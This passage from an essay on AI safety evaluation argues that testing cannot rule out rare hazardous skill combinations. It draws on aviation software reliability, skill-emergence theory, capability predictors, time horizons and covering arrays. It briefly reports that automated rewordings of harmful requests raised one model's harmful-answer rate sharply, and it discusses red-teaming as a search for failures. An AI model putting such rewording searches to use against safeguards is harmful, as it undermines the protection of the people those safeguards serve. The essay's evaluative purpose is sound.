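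Even a crude search can find prompts that are much riskier than an average suggests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to get past any safeguard. For one request, the most effective wording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. A tester who measured only the original wording would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly safe on that request.

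Testers can respond by sampling attacks instead of combinations. Jones and colleagues partly did this with queries that a model had written to elicit dangerous information, although their simulated attackers did not adapt. A developer could go further and treat each complete attempt by a skilled team as one test. If 30 independent teams all failed, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the success rate of similar teams. This is weak assurance for a lot of expert work, and it does not cover teams with more time, better tools or a new idea.

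A developer can also search for hazards, which testers call red-teaming. Eshra and colleagues note that red-teaming shows where a model fails but not how likely those failures are. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, or miss a hazard because the testers looked in the wrong place. A low failure rate in ordinary use, however, is poor evidence that a model will withstand a determined attacker, so a developer worried about both accidents and attacks needs both random sampling and red-teaming.

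### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced the same statistical problem decades before language models existed. Some aircraft software must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. In 1993, two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets this requirement.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

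They then considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as bugs were removed. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. That chance is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without failure justify only 50% confidence in another thousand, and 50% confidence in a billion hours requires a billion hours without failure first.

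Fixing bugs did not solve the problem either. Faults that cause frequent errors show up first, so each repair tends to reduce the risk by less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record before the repair is weaker evidence about the system after it.

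Unlike aircraft engineers, AI testers can run many copies of a model cheaply and do not have to wait for real flights. To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is at most one in a billion, they need 3 billion tests without a failure. These would cost $300 million at ten cents each, which a large developer could afford, but $300 billion at $100 each. Even a failure rate of one in a billion would amount to 8,250 of the 8.25 trillion combinations of five skills.

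Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011) that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, which made it more important to know whether the simulation and the method of judging results were trustworthy. With 3 billion AI tests, an automatic grader that raised a false alarm once in 1,000 answers would produce 3 million cases for people to check. A grader that consistently overlooked one kind of harm would be worse, because running more tests would not reveal the mistake.

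Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper, that it set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop likewise accepts that testing can establish an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, though in practice not one low enough for systems such as avionics.

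Anyone who wants to claim more than the tests can show has to rely on prior knowledge. In an example by Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who has seen 1,000 hours of testing but wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure from the start. A developer's good record provides only limited support. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and the observer began with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models this is 11/12, or about 92%, assuming the next model resembles the previous ten. A much stronger claim requires some reason to think that a model's results on the tested combinations predict its results on the rest.

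## The reply that general competence predicts untested combinations

A museum can hire a restorer after looking at a few finished pieces, because it expects someone who did those well to cope with most other combinations of material and damage. Testers can reason about AI models in much the same way, because models that score well on some tasks tend to score well on others. The shared factor behind these scores is general competence. If it explains most of the variation in scores, testers can estimate a model's competence from a modest number of tests and predict how it will do on the trillions of combinations they never run.

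This reply rejects the combinatorial argument's premise that testers can infer little about one combination from the result for another. If the reply is right, testers know enough about how the results are related to predict many of them from a few tests, as with the switches and the lamp.

### Why combinations might improve along with single skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) derives such a pattern from the way models improve with size. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Some loss is unavoidable, because a writer could have continued most sentences in several ways. The rest is called excess loss and reflects the model's mistakes in interpreting the text. Suppose a text describes councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A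 model that can't identify which group "they" refers to will give both equal probability and will often predict the following words badly too. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss.

The theory connects this loss to skills in four steps.

1. Arora and Goyal draw a graph with skills on one side and short texts on the other. A line joins each text to every skill that a reader needs to understand it. Each text needs s skills, drawn at random from the whole list.
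2. They define competence on a skill as the model's success rate on multiple-choice questions about texts that need the skill. Competence on a k-way combination is the success rate on texts that need all k skills.
3. They suppose that the model fails on a share θ of all texts. Nobody knows which texts these are, so the proof allows for every possibility, including failures that mostly hit the same skills.
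4. They show that the failures can't hit many skills hard, because each text mixes its skills at random. At least a share 1 − α of the skills have a failure rate of no more than βθ, provided that

H(θ) < s × θ × D(αβ‖α)

H is the binary entropy and D the relative entropy. The left side measures how many sets of texts the failures could occupy, and the right side measures how unlikely any one of those sets is to fall mainly on the same few skills. When the right side is larger, a random graph almost certainly contains no such set. For example, if each text needs eight skills and the model fails on 10% of texts, at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of at most about 31%.

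If a tenfold scale-up halves the failures, to 5% of texts, and the texts are joined at random in twos, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a failure. Each joined text needs 16 skills, which make eight random pairs. These are the same numbers as before, with pairs in place of single skills, so at least 80% of pairs have a failure rate of no more than about 31%. A second tenfold scale-up gives the same guarantee for combinations of four. In general, halving the excess loss gives combinations of 2k skills the guarantee that combinations of k skills had before. Real performance may be better than the guarantee in either case.

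Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a model that handles single skills well after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases in training data, to 10 trillion tokens, a larger model should be proficient in most combinations of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such combinations, so the training data can contain hardly any of them.

Arora and Goyal's result depends on the assumptions that the scaling law holds, that wrong answers track the excess loss to within about 10%, and that the test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts. They also assume that texts mix skills at random, but a real handbook on bronze nearly always combines chemistry with metalwork and rarely with contract law. The questions test only whether a model understands a text, not whether it could write one or act on it.

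Combinations of common skills improve sooner than combinations of rare ones, and a hazardous combination may well include a rare skill. The theory also can't predict how the overall improvement divides among fields such as mathematics, finance and science. A tester who knows only that the excess loss has halved can't tell whether combinations in chemistry have improved as much as the average.

### How well single skills predict combinations

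A year later, Arora and Goyal joined Zhao and colleagues in the training experiment on two small open models, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B did better. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each model got full marks, and it covers only the skills that appeared one at a time in the extra training. "Single" means extra training on texts with one skill each, and "full" adds texts that combine two or three other skills.

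| Skills combined | Llama, before | Llama, single | Llama, full | Mistral, before | Mistral, single | Mistral, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 87 | 96 | 85 | 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 28 | 43 | 78 | 48 | 64 | 86 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 8 | 20 | 49 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 13 |

The gains at four and five skills go beyond the 2023 theory, which covers only combinations no larger than those in the training texts. GPT-4 had written the training texts and also graded the answers, so the researchers repeated some of the grading with Claude 3 Opus. The improvement appeared with both graders, although Claude's scores were higher. For three skills drawn from the whole list, the full training raised Llama's success rate from 2% to 33% when GPT-4 graded the answers and from 7% to 57% when Claude did.

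The experiment also shows how poorly performance on single skills can predict performance on combinations. After the single-skill training, Llama got full marks on 87% of single-skill requests. If its errors had been independent, it would have succeeded on 66% (0.87^3) of requests for three skills together, but it succeeded on 5%. Part of this shortfall comes from the task, which allowed only two sentences for three skills. After the full training, the two models were almost equal on single skills, at 96% and 97%, yet Mistral succeeded about six times as often as Llama at combining five.

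These models were weak even by 2024 standards. The leading models that He and colleagues tested in 2026 lost far less when they combined skills, so single-skill results are a much better guide to how those models handle combinations. Still, a tester who wants to predict performance on combinations should test some combinations.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

A more direct test is to predict a model's result on a particular question and then check. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or volume of work. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on scales from 0 to "5 or more".

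The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's abilities on the same scales. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it has less of the second ability than the task demands. To make the actual predictions, they trained a statistical predictor for each model on the 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

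A predictor's score is how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 100%, and a coin toss scores 50%. The predictors scored about 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on tasks that were new to them, and 75% on whole benchmarks that were new to them. A model's average score does no better than a coin toss because it assigns every question the same chance of success. A rival predictor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, matched the 84% on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones.

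This is good evidence that results on tested tasks carry over to untested ones. But the predictors' accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as today's leading models do. It fell by 5 to 11 points for these models, compared with 1 to 6 for the others.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their data and expect accuracy to recover with a set of questions that covers the possible mixtures of demands. No set could include every mixture, because eighteen scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion, more than the 8.25 trillion combinations of five skills. But testing every mixture is unnecessary if success falls smoothly as demands rise, because the predictor can then estimate success on untested mixtures from results on similar ones.

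The same scales may also reduce the testing needed to measure a new model's abilities. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose small subsets of test questions. But neither approach has produced much evidence about agents. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their battery has only a modest number of tasks that require a model to interact and adapt, the kind that matters most for cyberattacks.

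### Time horizons and capability indices

METR's time horizons provide some predictions of this kind. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts an AI agent's success from that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks are in software.

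With this one number, a tester can make a rough prediction for any software task, given an estimate of how long an expert would take. The prediction's accuracy depends partly on the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

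The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

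Forecasts based on time horizons have had mixed results. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this already looked much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours METR reported in November come from a new, harder set of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the January guess may have been fairly good. Cotra also pointed out that agents had done some very well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser, which a naive reading of their horizons would not have predicted.

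Performance on work that is hard to check follows the trend less closely. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 now roughly meet the minimum standard for designing evaluations, which models clearly missed a year ago.

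The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is broader and combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic, whose models have gained on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Comparing rates of gain requires every point on the scale to represent the same amount of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure meets this requirement, and that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much.

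The order is still useful to testers, because if one model can do something dangerous, a model that ranks well above it on the index probably can too. But the index doesn't show which new combinations the stronger model has gained.

### Most combinations are not all combinations

Even if these methods improved enough to give the right answer for 99.99% of the five-way combinations of 1,000 skills, they would still be wrong about roughly 825 million combinations, any of which might be hazardous.

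Even this coverage is far more than the 2023 theory can usually guarantee. If each text needs eight skills, it contains 56 combinations of five. Any 0.01% of the combinations, or 825 million, therefore appear in at most 0.56% of the texts (56 × 0.01%). Under the theory, a model that fails on 0.56% of all texts could fail on every text that needs one of those combinations. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that a model may never learn many of the combinations.

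Some exceptions are larger and less obscure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Their success varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A prediction of 46% for both would have been 33 points too low for the first and 21 points too high for the second.

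A profile of several abilities, like the one Zhou and colleagues use, might have predicted part of this difference, which is a good reason to prefer it to a single number. But these categories were broad, and each was an average over many tasks. Particular combinations of five skills probably differ more, because averaging reduces extremes.

### Predicting presence and predicting absence

Suppose the predictions were excellent. The museum worried about fake bronzes wants to know whether a new model could help the dealer corrode a surface convincingly. A predictor compares the demands of the job with the model's abilities and gives an 80% chance of success. The museum has learned this without asking a model to help with a forgery, and it can start improving its laboratory checks, but the prediction doesn't stop the model from helping the dealer.

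A good predictor will indicate that a more competent model can manage a greater number of hazardous combinations. Predicting capabilities from general competence can therefore keep a developer from being surprised by a hazard, but for a strong model the prediction will often be that the hazard exists. The 2023 theory can only make predictions of that kind, because it gives lower limits on competence and no upper ones.

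Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how a general measure can indicate that a capability is present. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model crosses the threshold when overall capabilities progress, or seem likely to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research plausibly explains the increase. In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report on the company and concluded that it already had. Nobody had to test particular combinations of research skills to reach this view. The method works unusually well here because the threshold itself concerns general progress, unlike a threshold for biological weapons.

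It is easy to predict that a weak model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that can barely combine three literary skills in two sentences won't plan a cyberattack, so testers don't need to check its 8.25 trillion combinations of five skills. For a strong model, the predicted chance of success at each hazardous combination has to be extremely low. If there are 1,000 such combinations and the model has a 1% chance at each, it will manage ten on average. To be 95% sure that it can manage none, a tester would want the chances to add up to no more than 5%, or 0.005% each. On new benchmarks, the success rates that Zhou and colleagues predicted differed from the actual ones by about 4 percentage points on average. Although the error may well be smaller for tasks that are far too hard for a model, this average is 800 times the 0.005% limit.

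The usual measures also assume too high a success rate for this purpose. Ability scores and time horizons both mark the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, but an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a success needs only a much lower rate. Lewis makes a related point about scientific breakthroughs, where any success would be transformative and a higher success rate adds little.

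Even a correct prediction that models lack a capability may soon be out of date. If the best model's horizon is 27 hours, it is far from reliably completing a software task that takes an expert 108 hours. But if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, in about seven months a new model would have an even chance of completing that task.

Once a developer has good reason to expect a dangerous capability, confirming it matters less than finding out whether safeguards can keep people from using it. A hazardous combination of skills is harder to guard against than a single dangerous skill. Each skill in the combination is harmless alone and ordinary customers want it, so the safeguards have to recognise the combination rather than block the individual skills.

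## Whether failures depend on only a few factors at once

Results on tested combinations can predict results on untested ones only if the two are related. They might be related through low-order interactions, which are effects that depend on only a few factors at once, typically two or three. Suppose a model is good at translation and at chemistry but makes mistakes when it has to use both skills together. This interaction will probably affect every task that requires both, whatever else the task involves.

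If every surprise is like this, a tester with a list of 1,000 skills has 499,500 pairs to learn about, and results on pairs will predict results on combinations of five or ten. But some surprises may appear only when five particular skills are combined. Tests of smaller sets would not reveal these, and the tester would have 8.25 trillion combinations to search. Engineers who test ordinary software have the same problem and have collected data on how many factors real faults involve.

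### Covering arrays

Three on/off switches have eight possible settings. If every fault involves at most two switches, four tests are enough to find them all:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

For any two of the switches, the table includes all four settings (both off, both on, and each one on alone). Test 3 catches a fault that occurs whenever switches 1 and 3 are both on, but the tests miss a fault that needs all three switches on, because no test uses that setting.

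Engineers call such a table a covering array. This one comes from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The savings are much greater with more switches. Ten switches have 1,024 possible combinations of settings, but six tests cover every pair of settings, according to *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026). By the paper's exact formula, 14 tests are enough for 1,000 switches.

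NIST's best-known example has 34 switches, which can be set in 2^34, or about 17 billion, ways. Kuhn and his co-authors state that 33 tests cover every setting of every three switches. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches from 34, and each triple has eight settings, which makes 47,872 three-switch settings to cover. Each test covers 5,984 of them, one for each triple, so 33 tests cover each three-switch setting about four times on average.

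Even random tests would do fairly well. A random test has a one-in-eight chance of including any particular three-switch setting, so 81 random tests miss an average of about 0.96 of the 47,872 settings (47,872 × (7/8)^81). Since the average is below one, some set of 81 tests must miss none, and careful design reduces the number to 33. The minimum may be lower, because Grömping notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that the arrays in NIST's library are sometimes substantially larger than the best known ones.

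By the same calculation, about 160 tests could cover every setting of every three switches out of 1,000, and about 1,050 could cover every setting of every five. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of switches, but much faster with the number of factors that interact, especially when each factor has several values. In Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing*, an online pizza order has 184,320 possible forms. Covering every pair of choices takes 32 tests, every triple 150, every set of five 2,413 and every set of six 8,330.

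### How many factors real software faults involve

A covering array for triples is useful only if few faults need more than three factors to trigger them. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each fault. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is set to high and the time to 20 minutes, for example, the count is two. The three researchers compared their results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. NIST's 2010 guide added network security products to the comparison.

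The table shows the percentage of faults that need no more than the given number of conditions.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

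Kacker and Kuhn write in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody had reported a software failure that needed more than six conditions to trigger it. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes tests that cover all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though it acknowledges that they don't guarantee finding every defect.

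Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. The studies also cover only faults that somebody noticed and could describe, and a fault that needs 12 particular settings would rarely occur and be hard to diagnose. The 2010 guide adds that the faults left after testing may involve more variables than those already removed. The evidence is mixed. Faults in medical devices already on the market took fewer conditions to trigger than those in NASA's unfinished system, but faults in network security products, which were also in use, took more.

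The guide also suggests that the pattern arises because programs contain few complicated conditions. In the software of five aircraft systems, 74% of the 7,685 branching conditions depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two. Only 50 depended on five or more. A neural network doesn't consist of short conditions written by programmers, and every word of a prompt can affect its answer, so the software record is only weak evidence about AI models.

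### Why skills are harder to cover than switches

Covering arrays need so few tests because every software test sets every switch. If a test turns on 500 of 1,000 switches, it includes 255 billion sets of five switches that are all on. A task that uses ten of a model's 1,000 skills includes only 252 sets of five skills, about a billionth as many.

A collection of ten-skill tasks that includes every pair of skills at least once is called a covering design. Each task contains 45 pairs, so covering all 499,500 pairs takes at least 499,500/45 = 11,100 tasks. The table gives the corresponding lower limits for larger sets.

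| Sets to cover | Sets in each ten-skill task | Minimum number of tasks | Cost at 10 cents a task | Cost at $100 a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 11,100 | $1,110 | $1.1 million |
| Triples | 120 | 1.38 million | $138,000 | $138 million |
| Fours | 210 | 197 million | $19.7 million | $19.7 billion |
| Fives | 252 | 33 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 trillion |

If failures depend on at most two factors at once, a large developer can easily pay to test every pair, even with expensive agent tasks. It can also afford to test every combination of three if each test is cheap. Covering every combination of five takes at least 33 billion tasks, whereas the same coverage for 1,000 on/off switches takes only about 1,050 tests.

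Longer tasks would reduce these numbers. A 20-skill task contains 15,504 sets of five, so the minimum number of tasks needed to cover every set of five falls to about 530 million. But a model is more likely to fail somewhere in a longer task, and a failure reveals little about the skills the model had not yet used.

Covering a set of skills is also weaker evidence than covering a set of software switches. A software fault usually appears as soon as its conditions hold, but a task can include two skills and hardly test whether the model can combine them. In a ten-skill task, for example, the model may translate a handbook at the start and write a letter at the end without either step affecting the other.

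Many sets of skills also don't fit into any sensible task. Even for switches, Serra and colleagues show that finding the smallest array that covers all pairs is easy when every combination of settings is possible, but NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden. Their method still finds very good arrays quickly. For skills, the greater difficulty is writing thousands of realistic tasks that together pair the knight in Chinese chess with every other skill on the list.

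### Estimating interactions instead of covering them

A tester can also use results from many tasks to estimate how much each skill and each pair of skills raises or lowers performance, then add up these effects to predict results on untested tasks. For 1,000 skills, a statistical model with only single and pairwise effects has 500,501 unknowns: one for the baseline, 1,000 for the skills and 499,500 for the pairs. If interactions can involve up to five skills, the number rises to about 8.3 trillion.

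The mathematics is clearest with switches. Let xᵢ be 1 when switch i is on and −1 when it is off. Every function f of the switches is a sum over sets of switches, in which each set S contributes a coefficient c(S) multiplied by the xᵢ of its members. For a fault that occurs only when two switches are both on, the sum is

f = 1/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 + x₁x₂/4

This equals 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The degree of a function is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient, in this case two.

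In *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021) prove that a bounded function of low degree can be learned from few random tests. For a fixed degree and accuracy, the number of tests needed grows only logarithmically with the number of input variables.

1. They test random settings, with each switch equally likely to be on or off.
2. For every set of at most d switches, they estimate the coefficient by multiplying each result by the xᵢ of the set's members and averaging over all tests. The same tests serve for every coefficient.
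3. They drop the coefficients whose estimates are small and use the others to make predictions.

Each extra test reduces the chance of a bad estimate by a constant factor, so the number of tests needed for step 2 grows only with the logarithm of the number of coefficients. Step 3 works because a bounded function of low degree can have only a limited number of large coefficients, no matter how many switches it has. This follows from an inequality that Bohnenblust and Hille proved in the 1930s.

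The number of tests is at most proportional to

log(n/δ)/ε^(d+1)

where n is the number of switches, ε the allowed average squared error and δ the chance of exceeding it. An older method needed a number that grew roughly as n^d. With the new one, going from 1,000 switches to a million increases the number of tests by only about 70% when δ is 5%. Some growth is unavoidable, because if two switches have the same setting in every test, nobody can tell which of them causes a fault.

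The degree matters far more than the number of switches. With ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε^(d+1) is 1,000 for pairs and a million for groups of five, and the constant in front also rises steeply with the degree. The theorem is therefore more useful to a tester who has good reason to believe that only pairs or triples matter.

Its guarantee also covers only average error. A fault that needs 20 particular switches on appears in about one in a million random settings, so a prediction that ignores it has an average squared error of about one in a million. A function with such a fault has degree 20, but *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022) extends the results to functions that are only nearly of low degree, which can include such faults. Learning a low-degree model can therefore support the claim that surprises are rare, but it can't rule them out.

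Setting the switches at random would also mean writing tasks that each need about 500 skills, which nobody can do. If each task needs ten skills, a given pair comes up about once in 11,100 tasks. Observing each pair 100 times on average would take 1.11 million tasks and cost $111,000 at ten cents per task, which is still affordable. Structures other than low degree can also make testing easy. The lamp with 40 switches can have degree 40 and still take only 40 tests to work out.

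### Evidence from disturbed inputs

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs. They altered the photograph in one of five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in one of five ways, such as replacing letters with similar-looking digits. Each alteration had four strengths, which makes 20 changes to the photograph alone, 20 to the question alone and 400 joint changes. They ran every version of 1,500 questions on four small open models and collected 2.6 million answers. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred and when only the question was slightly garbled, but answered "brown" when both were altered.

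Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, correctly answered 540 and 658 questions in their original form and under all 40 single changes. The models failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on these questions, but Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one joint test on 29% of its questions and Qwen3-VL on 26%. Success under every single change therefore predicted the result of an individual joint test well, but less reliably predicted whether a model would pass every joint test on a question.

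Chance errors explain little of this. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of comparable successes turned into failures.

They then asked how many of the affected questions a tester could find with only 25 joint tests per question.

| Choice of the 25 joint tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
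| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random tests, but even the best of 64 arrays found fewer affected questions than starting with the strongest changes. In ordinary software, coverage seems to be a better guide. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, examined 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that a measure of how many value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

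The covering arrays treat the kind and strength of each change as separate factors, making four in all. They include every pair of values, but many failures occur only at particular combinations of all four. A tester could instead treat each failure as an interaction between just two factors, the version of the photograph and the version of the question. Each factor then has 20 altered versions, and covering all the pairs takes all 400 tests. Whether an interaction counts as low-order therefore depends on how finely the tester divides the factors, and the same is true when the factors are skills on a list.

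The learned order worked well because different models tended to fail under the same joint changes. This is encouraging for developers, who test one model after another. But learning the order requires results from earlier models. Collecting these from scratch would take 327,000 to 420,000 queries, so doing it makes sense mainly if a developer can reuse the results for several releases.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) found more support for low-order effects. They tried to predict a model's accuracy under three or four disturbances at once from its accuracy under one or two. If disturbances act independently, the separate accuracies can simply be multiplied. A model with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate disturbances should have an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. Since disturbances often interact, the researchers trained a second,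 simpler model on the results for single disturbances and pairs.

The method was tested on four image tasks and one language task. Three disturbances at six levels each, including zero, give 216 settings, of which 125 involve all three disturbances. More than 90% of predictions across all the settings were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, although this includes settings used in training. For larger groups of settings, the error in average accuracy was below 7%, and the method used 60% to 80% fewer model runs than full testing. Starting with single disturbances and pairs gave better predictions than testing the same number of settings chosen at random.

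The two studies are compatible because Arif and colleagues predicted averages over sets of inputs, while Wan and Wang looked for any exception on each question. Low-order results can predict an average well even if many individual inputs have exceptions.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), of Virginia Tech and NIST, point out another difference between AI models and ordinary software. A typical software fault appears whenever its conditions hold, so testers will find it if they test that combination of conditions once. An AI model learns from repeated examples, and how it handles a combination depends partly on how often that combination occurred in training. In experiments with several older machine-learning methods on one dataset, the researchers varied how evenly the training data covered different combinations. Less even coverage sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it,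 and the usual measures of a feature's importance didn't predict which. Adding data didn't always help.

If large language models behave similarly, two pairs of skills could look equally simple to a tester, but one could be much harder for the model because it appears far less often in the training data. Outside testers usually can't check how often a pair appears, since they don't have the data.

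### What a direct test on skills would look like

None of these experiments tested combinations of skills. Blurring a photograph and garbling a question make a single task harder, but they don't require a model to coordinate separate abilities, such as translating a handbook and planning a week's work. The disturbance studies also tested for unexpected failures rather than unexpected successes.

The training experiment by Zhao and colleagues allows a rough check on actual skills. After the full training, Llama 2 13B got full marks on 96% of requests for one skill and 78% of requests for two. Suppose its success rate is the product of a factor for each skill and a factor for each pair. The skill factor is then 0.96, and the pair factor is 0.78/0.96², or about 0.85. A request for five skills involves five skill factors and ten pair factors, so the predicted success rate is about 15%, but the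 actual rate was 2%. The same calculation predicts 35% for Mistral 7B, but the actual rate was 13%.

Pairwise effects alone therefore overestimated what these models could do, which is the safer mistake for someone looking for dangers. Adding a factor for each triple, estimated from the results for three skills, makes the estimate too low. It predicts that Mistral would succeed on only 1% of requests for five skills, but the actual rate was 13%. The calculation uses averages from two weak models, so it is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a plausible estimate based on low-order interactions can be wrong in either direction.

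A proper experiment could use 30 harmless skills that a grader can check reliably. These skills form 465 singles and pairs, and 173,971 sets of three, four or five. Researchers would test the singles and pairs, use those results to predict the results for the larger sets, then test the larger sets to check the predictions. Ten attempts at each single, pair and larger set would take about 1.7 million tests and cost roughly $174,000 at ten cents each. If each test were an agent task costing $100, researchers could afford to test only a small sample of the larger sets.

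The average error would show whether low-order effects explain most of the results. The researchers should also count the sets where the model succeeded despite a predicted chance near zero, because a dangerous capability could go unnoticed in the same way. With an open model whose training data are public, they could check whether these unexpected successes involve combinations rare in the data. Repeating the experiment on a newer model would show whether the same sets cause trouble again, as the joint changes did for Wan and Wang.

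Even if tests of pairs of skills predicted performance almost perfectly, they wouldn't show which combinations are harmful. A tester could correctly predict from them that a model can combine the five ordinary skills a forger needs, without realising that the combination could be used for forgery. Bottleneck tests have a similar limit, since somebody first has to identify the essential skill.

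## What changes after release and how release decisions allow for it

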